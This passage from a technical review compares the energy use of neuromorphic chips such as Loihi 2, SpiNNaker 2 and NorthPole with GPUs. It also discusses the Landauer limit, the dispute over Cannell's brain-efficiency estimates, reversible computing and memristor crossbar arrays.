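|---|---|---|---|
| Time per step | 0.005 to 0.012 ms | 1.1 to 2.4 ms | 2.4 ms |
| Energy for 150 steps | 0.0003 to 0.0008 J | 2.1 to 2.6 J | 15 to 18 J |

The GPU used 19,000 to 60,000 times as much energy as SpiNNaker 2. But the GPU took about 2.4 milliseconds per step whether the ring had 4 neurons or 512, which suggests that fixed overheads, such as starting each small calculation, took up most of the time. The largest version had only about 2,000 neurons in total. In 2018, a V100 with specialized software simulated the cortical model's 77,000 neurons in about 0.2 milliseconds per step, and by 2023 an RTX 4090 took about 0.03 milliseconds.

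Nourse and Quinn acknowledge that they did not fully optimize the programs for each machine, but they expect the neuromorphic advantage to persist. They are probably right about energy. From their figures, the GPU drew around 45 watts and SpiNNaker 2 about 0.4, so the difference in power accounts for a factor of about 100 in the energy gap, and the difference in running time accounts for the rest. If better software made the GPU as fast as SpiNNaker 2 without changing its power draw, it would still use about 100 times as much energy, because the GPU is too large for such a small network.

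The energy needed to move data on and off the chip cancelled much of the gain. Preparing and loading the network and reading back the results took 10 to 100 times as much energy with SpiNNaker 2 as the equivalent work did on the other machines. This overhead accounted for most of the energy used in runs of 150 steps, which last under two milliseconds. If, for example, loading took 20 joules more on SpiNNaker 2 and each run then saved 2 joules compared with the Intel processor, SpiNNaker 2 would use less energy overall only after ten runs.

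Nourse and Quinn point out that a robot controller running for hours would soon make up for the loading overhead. At the time of the study, however, the chip's software could not run this type of neuron in a continuous loop with its surroundings. It had to store every input spike in advance, and the spikes took up so much memory that the largest ring shrank from 524 neurons in a 150-step run to 35 in a 5,000-step run.

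Nourse and Quinn measured the energy the chip used over the whole cycle of loading, running and unloading, and assigned a share to the computation in proportion to the time it took. If the chip draws more power when computing than when waiting for data, this method underestimates the energy used for computing.

### A worm's nervous system on one chip

*Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (Rosen, Gaurav and Yi, 2026) shows a similar pattern. The study simulated all 302 neurons of a small worm on Loihi 2 for 0.3 seconds of biological time, in 15,000 steps. For comparison, it ran the model in NEURON, a general simulator, on a Jetson AGX Orin, a low-power NVIDIA computer with a GPU.

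| Network | Time on Loihi 2 | Time on Jetson | Energy on Loihi 2 | Energy on Jetson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 unconnected neurons | 0.0243 s | 12.5 s | 0.012 J | 11.7 J |
| 18 active neurons | 0.0242 s | 18.6 s | 0.012 J | 18.1 J |
| All 302 neurons | 0.0258 s | 31.2 s | 0.013 J | 28.5 J |

For the full network, Loihi 2 was 1,211 times faster than the Jetson and used about 2,200 times less energy. Its power was 1.8 times lower, at 0.51 watts against 0.92, so nearly all of the energy saving came from the shorter run. The energy accounting favours the Jetson, because Rosen and colleagues subtracted its idle power but included Loihi 2's.

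The software is the more serious problem. The Jetson took over 12 seconds to simulate two unconnected neurons, which can't reflect how much arithmetic a GPU can do. NEURON suits detailed models of many kinds of neuron, and a program written for simple leaky neurons would probably have been far faster. The comparison is useful for neuroscientists who already use NEURON and want quicker results, but it is weak evidence about the limits of the two chips.

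The task also suited Loihi 2 unusually well. Only the two neurons that the researchers stimulated, which sense touch near the worm's tail, fired. Another 16 changed voltage without firing, and the remaining 284 stayed silent. The Loihi 2 and NEURON simulations agreed fairly well on spike timing, but the correlation between their voltages was only 0.43 because the chip's standard neurons and synapses are simpler than those in the NEURON model.

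Larger brains can also fit on neuromorphic chips. Rosen and colleagues cite a 2025 simulation of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, on 12 Loihi 2 chips. They warn that connections between neurons will limit further growth. In their own study, a 17-fold increase in neurons, from 18 to 302, increased memory use about 121-fold.

### Ordinary AI networks

Intel's best-known efficiency figure for Hala Point, 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt (TOPS/W), comes from the test with random inputs described earlier. Intel achieved it without batching, so each input could go through the network as soon as it arrived.

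Hala Point's efficiency rating is about twice that of Vera Rubin data centres, which are rated at about 7 TOPS/W for 8-bit arithmetic. But Hala Point's figure counts the operations that a dense network of the same size would need. With a tenth of the connections and a tenth of the neurons active, the chips actually do about 1% of those operations, or 0.15 TOPS/W. By that measure, Vera Rubin is nearly 50 times more efficient.

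Intel's way of counting is reasonable if the sparse network does the same job as the dense one, but a test with random noise can't establish that. Vera Rubin's rating is also generous, since it assumes every arithmetic circuit is busy. A fairer test would give both machines the same real task, require the same accuracy, and let each use the network that suits it best.

Neuromorphic chips also differ greatly from one another on dense networks. For the small network mentioned earlier, Yousefzadeh gives times of 3.4 milliseconds on the first Loihi, 1 on SpiNNaker 2 and 7 on SENECA. Energy use differs 52-fold between Loihi and SpiNNaker 2, which is more than many claimed advantages over GPUs, so a result from one chip is weak evidence about the whole category.

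### Language models

Language models are hard to run on neuromorphic chips because they have so many weights. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu et al., 2025) describes a model with 370 million weights adapted for that chip. The model suits Loihi 2 because it avoids the large matrix multiplications of most language models and carries information forward in the neurons' state. In preliminary results, the model on Loihi 2 ran up to three times as fast as conventional language models on a small GPU for portable devices, with half the energy. The gain is useful but far smaller than the thousandfold savings on tiny spiking networks.

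IBM's NorthPole, which doesn't use spikes, has run larger models. *Breakthrough Low-Latency, High-Energy-Efficiency LLM Inference Performance Using NorthPole* (Appuswamy et al., 2024) describes running a model with 3 billion weights on 16 NorthPole cards. The system produced 28,356 tokens a second, and each user waited less than a millisecond between tokens, which implies that it served nearly 30 users at once. The cards drew 672 watts, or about 0.024 joules per token, not counting the server that housed them.

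IBM's team reported that its chip generated 72.7 times as many tokens per joule as a GPU running at its lowest latency. That is the right comparison for a user who wants the fastest possible reply, but it is less relevant to a company that can delay requests slightly, because batching them would greatly lower the GPU's energy per token.

A later IBM prototype, a rack of 288 NorthPole cards, ran a language model with 8 billion weights while drawing about 30 kilowatts. No one seems to have published measurements of a much larger language model running on neuromorphic hardware in 2026. Kimi K2, the model in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin projections, has about a trillion weights, 125 times as many as the model on the IBM rack and 2,700 times as many as the one on Loihi 2.

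Running larger models would take a lot of hardware because all the weights have to fit on the chips. At 17 million 8-bit weights per chip, a model with 370 million weights needs at least 22 Loihi 2 chips. A model with a trillion weights would need nearly 60,000 chips, or more than 50 Hala Points. NorthPole would need more than 5,000 cards for a model that size, assuming the same ratio of cards to weights as in the 3-billion-weight test. Either system might use little energy per token if it served enough users, but even the smallest version that could hold the model would be very large.

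### Physics equations

Scientific computing may suit neuromorphic hardware better. To calculate how heat spreads through a metal plate, for example, engineers divide the plate into a mesh of small pieces. The temperature at each point depends on the temperatures at neighbouring points, so the full problem is a huge set of equations with only a few terms each.

Theilman and Aimone (2025), from Sandia, solved problems of this kind on Loihi 2 in *Solving sparse finite element problems on neuromorphic hardware*. They gave each mesh point a small group of spiking neurons and derived the connections from the equations, so the network needed no training. The neurons exchange spikes until the values they represent satisfy the equations. The method achieved useful accuracy, and doubling the number of cores nearly halved the time. These results show that spiking chips can do conventional numerical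 work, but good scaling alone doesn't show that Loihi 2 would beat a GPU.

### Why the advantage comes and goes

In *Neuromorphic Computing*, James Aimone (2025) also proposes a theory of which tasks should suit neuromorphic hardware. He describes a calculation by its work, the total number of operations, and its depth, the longest chain of operations that must follow one another. Adding eight numbers has a work of seven, because it takes seven additions, and a depth of three, because those additions can be done in three rounds: four pairs, then two pairs, then one.

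| | Conventional computer | Ideal neuromorphic computer |
|---|---|---|
| Time grows with | work divided by the number of processors, but never less than the depth | depth |
| Hardware grows with | the number of processors, plus memory | work, or less if the same neurons are reused |
| Energy grows with | work | the total change in the network's state |

An ideal neuromorphic computer gives each operation its own neurons, so it runs operations in parallel wherever possible. The hardware therefore has to grow with the calculation, and a conventional computer with as many processors would be just as fast. Real neuromorphic chips are slower than this ideal because each core processes its neurons one at a time. Loihi 2 has up to 8,192 neurons per core, so in the worst case it could take 8,192 times as long as the ideal machine.

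The important difference is in energy. Aimone estimates the energy of one time step as roughly

E = a × N + b × f × N + c × f × S + d × L × f × S

where N is the number of neurons, S the number of synapses, f the share of neurons that fire, and L the average distance a spike travels. The constants a, b, c and d are the energies for updating a neuron, producing a spike, applying a weight and moving a spike a unit of distance. Every term except the first contains f, so a network that falls silent uses very little. Moving spikes should usually cost the most, since synapses outnumber neurons and distances grow with the size of the machine.

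A conventional program that updates all 10,000 mesh points in a physics problem at each of 100 steps does a million updates. If every point is active at first but activity falls by a tenth at each step as the answer settles, an ideal neuromorphic program does about 100,000. This saves nine-tenths of the energy if each update uses the same energy on both machines. A mesh also keeps L small, because each point communicates only with its neighbours.

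A dense layer of an ordinary AI network has none of these advantages. The number of synapses grows with the square of the number of neurons, and energy use grows at the same rate on both kinds of machine. If only 10% of the neurons fire, the neuromorphic chip does a tenth of the work, but its energy use still quadruples when the number of neurons in each layer doubles. Limiting each neuron to 100 inputs would help more, because doubling the neurons would then only double the synapses.

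Aimone concludes that neuromorphic hardware probably has no theoretical advantage that holds for every algorithm. He suggests that recurrent networks, which reuse the same neurons at every step, suit it better than ordinary layered networks, but he considers it an open question whether they can save energy at scale and still perform competitively. The language model on Loihi 2 is an early attempt at this. He also thinks the hardware is promising for tasks made up of many different small calculations, such as following links in a large network or simulating people who each behave differently. GPUs handle these tasks poorly because they work best when thousands of circuits do the same thing at once.

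The theory describes how the need for computing resources grows with the size of a task, but for a task of a given size the constant factors can matter more. Aimone notes that researchers rarely measure these factors separately. The theory also assumes that a conventional computer repeats all its work at every step, which isn't always true. In the cortical model, only about 25 of the 77,000 neurons fire in an average step, and Knight and Nowotny's GPU program read the synapses of only those neurons, so software can achieve part of the saving that spikes provide.

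This helps to explain why GPUs did so well on the cortical model and so badly on the worm. Each of those 25 spikes reaches nearly 4,000 synapses, so a GPU has almost 100,000 weights to add at every step and can use many circuits at once. With only two active neurons in the worm, it has almost no work to do in parallel, and fixed overheads take up most of the time. Neuromorphic chips have their clearest advantage when there is too little activity to fill a GPU and when input must be processed as it arrives instead of in batches.

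### Why training is harder

All the results so far are for networks whose weights stay fixed while they run. Training is harder, partly because backpropagation relies on how small changes in weights affect the output, and an all-or-nothing spike hides those effects. The neuron in the first example reached 0.8, below its threshold of 1.0. If a weight rises slightly and the total becomes 0.81, the neuron still doesn't fire, so the output doesn't show that the change was in the right direction. At the threshold, the output jumps from 0 to 1. Developers usually treat this jump as a smooth slope during training, which works but makes the calculated corrections approximate.

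Training a spiking network is also difficult because a spike may affect the output many steps later. The standard method therefore records every neuron's state at every step and then works backwards. For a million neurons, 100 steps and one byte per state, the record takes 100 megabytes. Loihi 2's cores have about 25 megabytes of memory in total, which must also hold the weights. A GPU has room for the record but must still process the steps in order, which is one reason training is slow even on GPUs.

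Learning also requires weights that are not stored together. A chip groups the weights of each neuron's outgoing synapses, because it needs them when the neuron fires. Many learning rules also change the weights of the neuron's incoming synapses at that moment, and those are scattered across memory. Backpropagation has the same problem, since it sends errors from receiving neurons back to sending ones. Knight and Nowotny's program kept a second index for finding incoming synapses, which doubled the memory needed for these connections. Some chips avoid the problem by saving up the changes and applying them later, or by using simpler rules. An earlier study that Knight and Nowotny cite found that, even in the best case, a simple learning rule slowed SpiNNaker down about sixfold.

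Aimone leaves learning out of his calculations, but his account of energy suggests why learning would use a lot of it. Training a large network normally changes most of its weights repeatedly, and each change alters the state of the machine. The error signals are also ordinary numbers rather than spikes, and they reach most neurons, including many that didn't fire. During training, a spiking network therefore loses much of the sparsity that otherwise keeps its energy use low. Learning rules that use only local spikes avoid some of this energy use, but they haven't yet matched backpropagation on large AI models.

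Even a network that needs no conventional training can depend on a GPU. Nourse and Quinn simulated every allowed setting in parallel on a consumer GPU to find the input timings that produced a desired movement, then picked the best setting for each neuron. GPUs are good at this kind of search because it involves many copies of the same calculation.

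## How far can the energy per operation still fall?

Ordinary transistors could become about 200 times more efficient, according to one detailed estimate, and the laws of physics allow far more. By NVIDIA's ratings, a Rubin GPU uses about 51 femtojoules for a 4-bit operation. That is 17 million times the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit can produce. Engineers disagree about how much of that gap they could ever close, and about whether evolution has already come close to the practical limit.

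### The Landauer limit

Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever its value was before. The memory could start in either of two states, but it can end in only one. Physicists measure this kind of uncertainty by entropy, which is k ln W for a system with W equally likely states, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 x 10^-23 joules per kelvin). Erasing the bit therefore lowers the memory's entropy from k ln 2 to zero. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T, that takes heat of

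E = kT ln 2

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the Landauer limit for erasing one bit is 2.97 x 10^-21 joules. Cooling a chip lowers the limit, but even a perfect refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the cooling saved.

Rolf Landauer derived the formula in 1961 for a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), Wolpert, of the Santa Fe Institute, describes a newer, more general version, in which the minimum is the temperature T times the drop in entropy. If a bit is already 0 nine times out of ten, erasing it removes less uncertainty, and the minimum falls to 1.4 x 10^-21 joules, though any real process has additional losses.

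### Why real operations take so much more

One reason is reliability. Heat jostles the electrons that store a bit. If an energy barrier of height E holds the bit, the chance of an error is roughly e^(−E/kT). With a barrier of kT ln 2, that chance is one half, so the bit is useless. Suppose a chip has 80 billion transistors and a tenth of them switch at each of 1.83 billion clock ticks a second. To limit errors to about one a month, the chip needs a barrier of about 59 kT, or 85 times the Landauer limit. A conventional circuit turns all of that energy into heat when it switches.

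Charging a circuit faster also wastes more energy. When a supply at voltage V suddenly charges a component with capacitance C, it loses ½CV² as heat, however small the resistance R of the connection. If the voltage instead rises gradually over a time t much longer than RC, the loss is only about CV² × RC/t. Charging over 100 times RC would cut the loss to a fiftieth of ½CV², but the chip would be much slower.

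A multiplication also involves many switches. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, start with a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers using 16 AND gates and 12 adders. It needs about 300 transistors, and roughly 30 of them switch during each multiplication. Real chips also need control circuits. Ho and colleagues estimate that NVIDIA's H100 GPU has about ten times as many transistors for each 16-bit operation as the multiplier alone would need.

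Wires often use more energy than the arithmetic. A wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 0.2 picofarads per millimetre, so at 0.65 volts each change of value uses about 42 femtojoules per millimetre, nearly as much as a 4-bit operation on a Rubin GPU. Shrinking a chip barely helps, because capacitance per millimetre stays about the same while the total length of wire grows. Thinner wires also have more resistance, which slows the signal. Better insulation could lower the capacitance by a factor of four at most, but the materials needed are often too brittle for chipmaking.

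The figures below, apart from the Landauer limit, come from Ho and colleagues and describe chips of around 2023:

| Event | Femtojoules |
|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at the Landauer limit | 0.000003 |
| Switching one logic gate | 0.1 to 100 |
| One 16-bit floating-point operation | about 150 |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Reading one bit from external memory | about 5,000 |

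Reading a 4-bit weight from external memory therefore takes about 20,000 femtojoules, about 400 times the energy a Rubin GPU uses for the arithmetic. Neuromorphic chips avoid most of this memory energy, but their transistors still use energy when they switch.

*The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026), which proposes a chip for robots, treats the Landauer limit only as an ultimate floor. It calculates a practical floor by multiplying the number of gates an operation needs by the energy required to charge each gate at the supply voltage.

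### Is the brain close to the limit?

Ma and Guo calculate that the brain uses only 1.26 times the Landauer minimum. They assume that each operation erases 128 bits, or two 64-bit numbers. At their maximum of 6.24 x 10^18 operations a second, the minimum is 2.37 watts, which they compare with the roughly 3 watts that the brain uses for computation and communication. If each operation involved two 8-bit numbers instead, the minimum would be 0.3 watts. If the brain also did only 10^15 operations a second, Carlsmith's central estimate, the minimum would be about 0.00005 watts and the brain would use 60,000 times as much.

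The physicists Carlsmith consulted doubted that the brain comes anywhere near the Landauer limit of kT ln 2 per bit erased. Wolpert accepted dividing the brain's power by kT ln 2 as a first rough cap on its rate of bit erasures. He said a rigorous version would be a large research project, partly because the brain keeps taking in new information and its bits are correlated over long distances. He expected the cap to be a substantial overestimate, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its fibre. Ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, come within a factor of about 100 of the limit, and he expected neurons to be much less efficient. He put silicon computers seven or eight orders of magnitude from the limit.

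In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel points out that the nerves that tell a leg to kick use far more energy than the Landauer limit requires for such a simple message, apparently because a large system with many moving parts needs redundancy. Notes from another conversation, with a Professor Kaplan, compare using the Landauer limit to cap the brain's computation with using the world's population to cap the number of fraudulent votes in an American election. Kaplan still found the cap useful against claims that the brain's computation could be almost unlimited, according to Open Philanthropy.

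### Cannell's argument

In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), by contrast, Jacob Cannell argued that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the energy limits for its size, which would leave less room for sudden gains in AI hardware. His argument starts with the assumption that a bit needs from 0.1 electronvolts (eV) for low reliability to 1 eV (1.6 x 10^-19 joules) for high reliability. At room temperature, 1 eV is more than 50 times the Landauer limit.

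Cannell then treats each synapse as an analogue multiplier that represents a value by the number of charged particles that flow. With N particles, that number varies randomly by about √N, so the synapse can distinguish only about √N levels. Eight bits, or 256 levels, would take at least 65,000 particles, and Cannell uses 100,000. At about 0.1 eV per particle, each multiplication takes 10,000 eV, or 1.6 femtojoules. He calculates a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain.

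Cannell thinks wires need at least as much energy. He treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that must lose energy to pass on a bit reliably. At 1 eV per tile, sending a bit one millimetre takes about 100 femtojoules. Very low voltages and elaborate error correction could reduce this to about 10. His figures imply that the brain has about a million kilometres of nerve fibres carrying an average of ten bits a second, which would need up to another watt. He estimates the brain's total power at 10 watts, so it could not use much less.

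Cannell also estimates how much energy the brain saves by storing its synaptic weights where it uses them. He estimates that if a GPU had to read 10^15 bits of weights 100 times a second from external memory 3 centimetres away, the wires alone would use 300 kilowatts. The brain sends only the neurons' outputs over long distances, so by his estimate it moves about 10,000 times less data.

Katti and colleagues cite an estimate that communication in the brain's grey matter uses about 1.67 watts and computation only 0.05 watts, which supports the view that wiring is important. But 0.05 watts is less than Cannell's minimum for the synapses' multiplications. Either the estimate includes much of the synapses' work in communication, or the synapses don't do as much precise multiplication as Cannell assumes.

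His choice of eight bits greatly affects his estimate because each extra bit of precision quadruples the number of particles. Cannell cites measurements of about five bits per synapse on average, which would take only about 1,000 particles, a hundredth of his figure. He argues that the most precise synapses dominate the total. That may be true, but the total then depends on how many of them there are.

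### What his critics dispute

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, disputes each step. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but the laws of physics allow a computer to recover most of that energy and lose only kT ln 2. Multiplication doesn't have to be analogue either. DaemonicSigil puts Cannell's minimum for an 8-bit multiplication at about 6,000 eV, whereas a digital one could in principle erase just 16 bits at 0.02 eV each, for a total of 0.32 eV. Moving information also has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

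Cannell replied that he was describing conventional computers, which do throw the energy away, and that brains do too. He agreed that he should have said "limits for conventional computation", which resolves much of the disagreement. DaemonicSigil's 0.32 eV is correct as a thermodynamic minimum, but nobody knows how to build a multiplier that approaches it. Cannell's figure applies to machines that people can build, so it can't rule out better ones.

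Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher whose views Cannell was criticizing, objected in the discussion of *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023) that transmitting one spike across a synapse takes about 10,000 molecules, which the cell must then pump back along with thousands of ions. He could not see how this could be within a factor of 1,000 of the limit. Cannell replied that the synapse also stores a weight, multiplies by it and adjusts it, and needs many particles to do this precisely. This explains the large number of particles, but it again assumes that synapses need high precision.

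The dispute over wires is harder to resolve because the two sides use different physics. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Steven Byrnes (2023) argues that the voltage on a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises everywhere at practically the same time. He concludes that the signal does not pass from tile to tile, so there is no chain of separate bits to copy and no Landauer energy loss for each nanometre.

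He attributes the losses in present chips to a mismatch between the voltages that transistors and wires need. A transistor blocks current with an energy barrier, and it needs about 500 millivolts to make the barrier high enough that few electrons leak over it. A wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts for its signal to stand out clearly from electrical noise. Chips use 500 millivolts for both because that is much simpler. Since energy rises with the square of the voltage, the wires use roughly 500,000 times as much energy as they need.

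Several kinds of device could let chips send signals at much lower voltages. A tiny converter at each transistor could raise a 1-millivolt signal to 500 millivolts. A mechanical switch could carry the charge of 1,000 electrons instead of one, so half a millivolt would produce the same barrier as 500 millivolts does in a transistor. Byrnes thinks such devices are physically sound, and some have worked in laboratories, but he doubts that manufacturers will soon be able to put billions of them on a chip. Light avoids most of the loss in wires, but Cannell notes that its wavelength makes optical parts too bulky for short connections. A recent optical link he cites used 5,000 femtojoules per bit, so it would save energy only over distances above about 5 centimetres.

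Another critic, spxtr, tested Cannell's wire limit on a real product, a 100-metre coaxial cable. With 1 watt going in at 5 gigahertz, about nine-tenths of the power turns into heat, but the cable could in theory carry 160 billion bits a second. This works out to about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 200 times below Cannell's lower figure of 10. The example shows that 10 femtojoules isn't a general limit for electrical signals, but the cable is far too thick for a chip, and chip wires may not be able to match it.

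The prize contest attracted more than 100 comments. Its organizer, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, gave $150 each to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil, one of Ho's co-authors (*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, 2023). He judged entries as a layman, on whether they added new and substantial technical arguments, so the awards don't establish who was right. He had once given a talk on Cannell's views but now called himself "much more skeptical". He thought the tile model was probably invalid, though he still valued Cannell's discussion of the trade-offs in computer design.

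Cannell's wire theory looks wrong, but his estimate for conventional hardware may be about right. Ho and colleagues use a different method and estimate a limit of about 1,300 eV for a 4-bit operation. A multiplier's circuitry grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so an 8-bit operation would need about 5,300 eV, close to the 6,000 eV that DaemonicSigil attributes to Cannell. The match is partly luck, since both estimates are very uncertain. If the brain does 10^14 to 10^15 operations a second on 20 watts, each operation uses 24 to 240 times the 8-bit limit.

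### The limits of ordinary transistors

Katti and colleagues put the minimum energy for CMOS, the standard transistor technology, at around 100 femtojoules per operation and argue that further progress will need new devices and materials. They attribute the figure partly to Ho and colleagues, whose own estimate is nearly 500 times lower, at 0.21 femtojoules for a 4-bit operation.

Ho and colleagues assume that the minimum energy for one switch is between 3 x 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules, or 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit, and that an operation takes 30 to 3,000 switches. Multiplying these gives 0.0009 to 3 femtojoules per operation, with a geometric midpoint of 0.05 femtojoules. Adding the energy used by wires and by current leaking through idle transistors raises the estimate to 0.21 femtojoules. They aimed for accuracy within a factor of ten, but the range for switching alone is much wider.

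They described this limit as about 200 times better than the chips of 2023, and Rubin's 51 femtojoules is about 240 times the limit. Chips haven't moved further from it. The ratio is larger because their comparison seems to assume that a 4-bit operation takes a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one, while on Rubin it takes about a ninth, by NVIDIA's ratings.

The lower limit also depends on precision. The limits below scale the 4-bit estimate by the square of the number of bits. This is a rough guide, because the energy used in wires may not scale the same way. The Rubin figures use NVIDIA's ratings and count only the GPU's own power.

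| Precision | Estimated CMOS limit, femtojoules | Rubin GPU, femtojoules |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 0.2 | 51 |
| 8-bit | 0.9 | 103 |
| 16-bit | 3.4 | 450 |
| 64-bit | 54 | 9,000 |

A floor of 100 femtojoules is therefore plausible for 64-bit arithmetic but far too high for the lower precision that AI uses. Rubin's 4-bit operations already use less energy than that.

Intel's rating for Hala Point also appears to be below it, at 15 TOPS/W, or about 67 femtojoules per 8-bit operation. But that rating counts operations the chips skip, so it doesn't show how little energy a transistor can use. The chips use about 6,700 femtojoules for each operation they actually perform.

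Sarpeshkar (1998), in *Analog Versus Digital*, acknowledged that a floating-point operation is more precise than a synaptic one, but that a synapse also filters its input over time and adapts. He ignored these differences because electronics was so many orders of magnitude less efficient than biology. Now that the best chips use tens of femtojoules per operation and a brain may use about 20, the definition of an operation can determine which is more efficient. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) argues that efficiency comparisons are meaningful only when researchers state what they include and how they count it.

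The estimate by Ho and colleagues suggests that a brain-sized exascale machine would be hard to run on 20 watts, but doesn't rule it out. At the estimated limit of 0.21 femtojoules per operation, 10^18 4-bit operations a second would take about 210 watts. A 20-watt chip at that limit would manage about 10^17, the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain's neurons and synapses. Reaching 10^18 on 20 watts would take 0.02 femtojoules per operation, which is possible only if switches, overheads and wires all turn out better than the central estimate, or if skipped operations are counted.

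### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle go below it. An AND gate loses information, because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. A gate that outputs one input unchanged, along with whether the two inputs differ, loses nothing, because its outputs determine both inputs. Engineers can build an entire computer from gates that lose no information.

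The hardware would also have to recover its electrical energy by charging and discharging its circuits gradually, as in the formula for slow switching, and returning the charge to the supply. This could save energy even in a chip that uses far more than the Landauer limit per operation, but only if the chip runs slowly and its timing is precise. Ho and colleagues leave such designs out of their estimate because manufacturers would have to redesign their circuits substantially.

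Wolpert doubts that reversible logic helps at all, because a reversible computer has to keep a record of its intermediate steps, and erasing that record before the next task would cancel the energy saving. The usual answer is to copy the result and then run the calculation backwards, which returns the record to its blank starting state without erasing any bits. A calculation with a million intermediate bits and a 64-bit answer would then have to erase only the answer and, eventually, the input. But it would take about twice as many steps and need enough memory for the whole record. Wolpert's objection still applies to the input, though erasing it matters little in a long calculation.

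Noise is a more practical difficulty. Conventional circuits remove small errors at every step by restoring each signal to a clean 0 or 1, which uses energy. In his summary for the contest, Cannell argues that errors in a reversible computer would build up until something corrected them, and that correcting them means erasing information. He also expects such machines to be larger, slower and more sensitive to disturbance. In 2023 he described research on reversible computing as little more than the work of one researcher, Michael Frank, and some graduate students. Wolpert said in 2020 that leading physics journals rarely published papers on it.

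## Which new devices could shrink a brain-scale machine?

A brain-scale neuromorphic machine would be large mainly because each synapse takes up so much chip area. Loihi 2 and most other digital chips store weights in SRAM, which usually needs six transistors per bit. Loihi 2 has room for about 34 million 4-bit weights in 31 square millimetres, so 10^14 of them would take about 90 square metres of chips. Those chips would also have to exchange spikes, and Ho and colleagues estimate that sending a bit to another chip takes up to 17 times as much energy as sending it across the same one. Engineers are trying to make synapses smaller with new kinds of memory and to pack chips more tightly. A few want to replace ordinary electronics with superconductors, light or living cells.

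### How a grid of resistances multiplies

A single memristor can store several bits. In one kind, a voltage forms or breaks a thin conducting thread through an insulating layer. Another kind, phase-change memory, uses pulses of heat to switch a material between a crystalline form that conducts well and a disordered form that conducts poorly. Partial changes give values in between. Both kinds keep their values without power.

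Engineers place these devices in a grid, one at each point where a row wire crosses a column wire. The weight is the device's conductance, which is the inverse of its resistance. The chip applies each input to a row as a voltage. By Ohm's law, the current through a device is its conductance multiplied by the voltage. By Kirchhoff's current law, currents that flow into the same column wire add together. The current from column i is therefore

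Iᵢ = Σ Gᵢⱼ × Vⱼ

where Vⱼ is the voltage on row j and Gᵢⱼ is the conductance of the device that joins that row to the column, as *Design Space Exploration of In-Memory Computing Implementations for Discrete Fourier Transform* (2026) sets out. Here is a grid with two rows and two columns, with conductances in microsiemens (µS) and currents in microamps (µA):

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
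| Row 1, at 0.2 volts | 10 µS gives 2 µA | 20 µS gives 4 µA |
| Row 2, at 0.1 volts | 30 µS gives 3 µA | 40 µS gives 4 µA |
| Total current | 5 µA | 8 µA |

The grid has multiplied a vector of two inputs by a matrix of four weights, which is most of what a neural network layer does. All four multiplications happen at once, and no weight has to move. A grid with 256 rows and 256 columns does 65,536 multiplications in one step. Since a conductance can't be negative, chips represent each weight as the difference between the conductances of two or more devices.

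IBM built one of the most complete chips of this kind. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) describes its 64 grids, which together hold 4.2 million weights, with four phase-change devices for each weight. The chip did all the main calculations for networks that recognize small photographs and predict text, and was almost as accurate as ordinary software. Its best efficiency was 9.76 TOPS/W, or about 100 femtojoules per operation, but the team ran its experiments in a slower, more precise mode. Katti and colleagues report 2.48 TOPS/W for that mode, or about 400 femtojoules per operation.

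The chip doesn't save any area either, because the circuits around its small phase-change devices take up a lot of space. It covers 144 square millimetres and holds about 29,000 weights per square millimetre. Loihi 2 fits nearly 40 times as many 4-bit weights into the same space, though Intel used a newer manufacturing process.

### Noise and drift

A memristor rarely takes exactly the intended conductance. If the 30 µS device in the example came out at 33 µS, the first column would deliver 5.3 µA instead of 5, an error of 6%. Programming each device repeatedly and checking the result reduces such errors but takes time.

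Conductances also drift after programming. If all four fell by a tenth, the chip could correct its results by dividing them by 0.9. But if each drifted by a different amount, no single factor would correct the results, and engineers would have to recalibrate the chip or retrain the network.

Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, conclude that developers can't train a network once and copy its weights to many analogue chips, because each chip needs at least some training of its own. Researchers call this "mortal computation" because what the network has learned is lost when its hardware fails. Developers could then no longer spread a model's training energy over many copies. Results from Le Gallo and colleagues at IBM suggest the problem is less severe, at least for small networks. They calibrated their chip once and then ran several networks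 without adjusting it for each. They still had to correct for differences between the chip's own circuits, and nobody seems to have shown that a large language model would tolerate the remaining errors.

### The cost of converting signals, and a flash chip that shows it

The currents that leave a grid are analogue but the rest of the chip is digital, so an analogue-to-digital converter (ADC) has to turn each current into a number. Ulmann and colleagues warn of an "ADC wall", where these converters use more energy and area than the analogue calculation. Katti and colleagues disagree about the energy. They consider conversion a secondary problem for IBM's phase-change chip and are more concerned about variation between devices and the small number of weights per unit of area.

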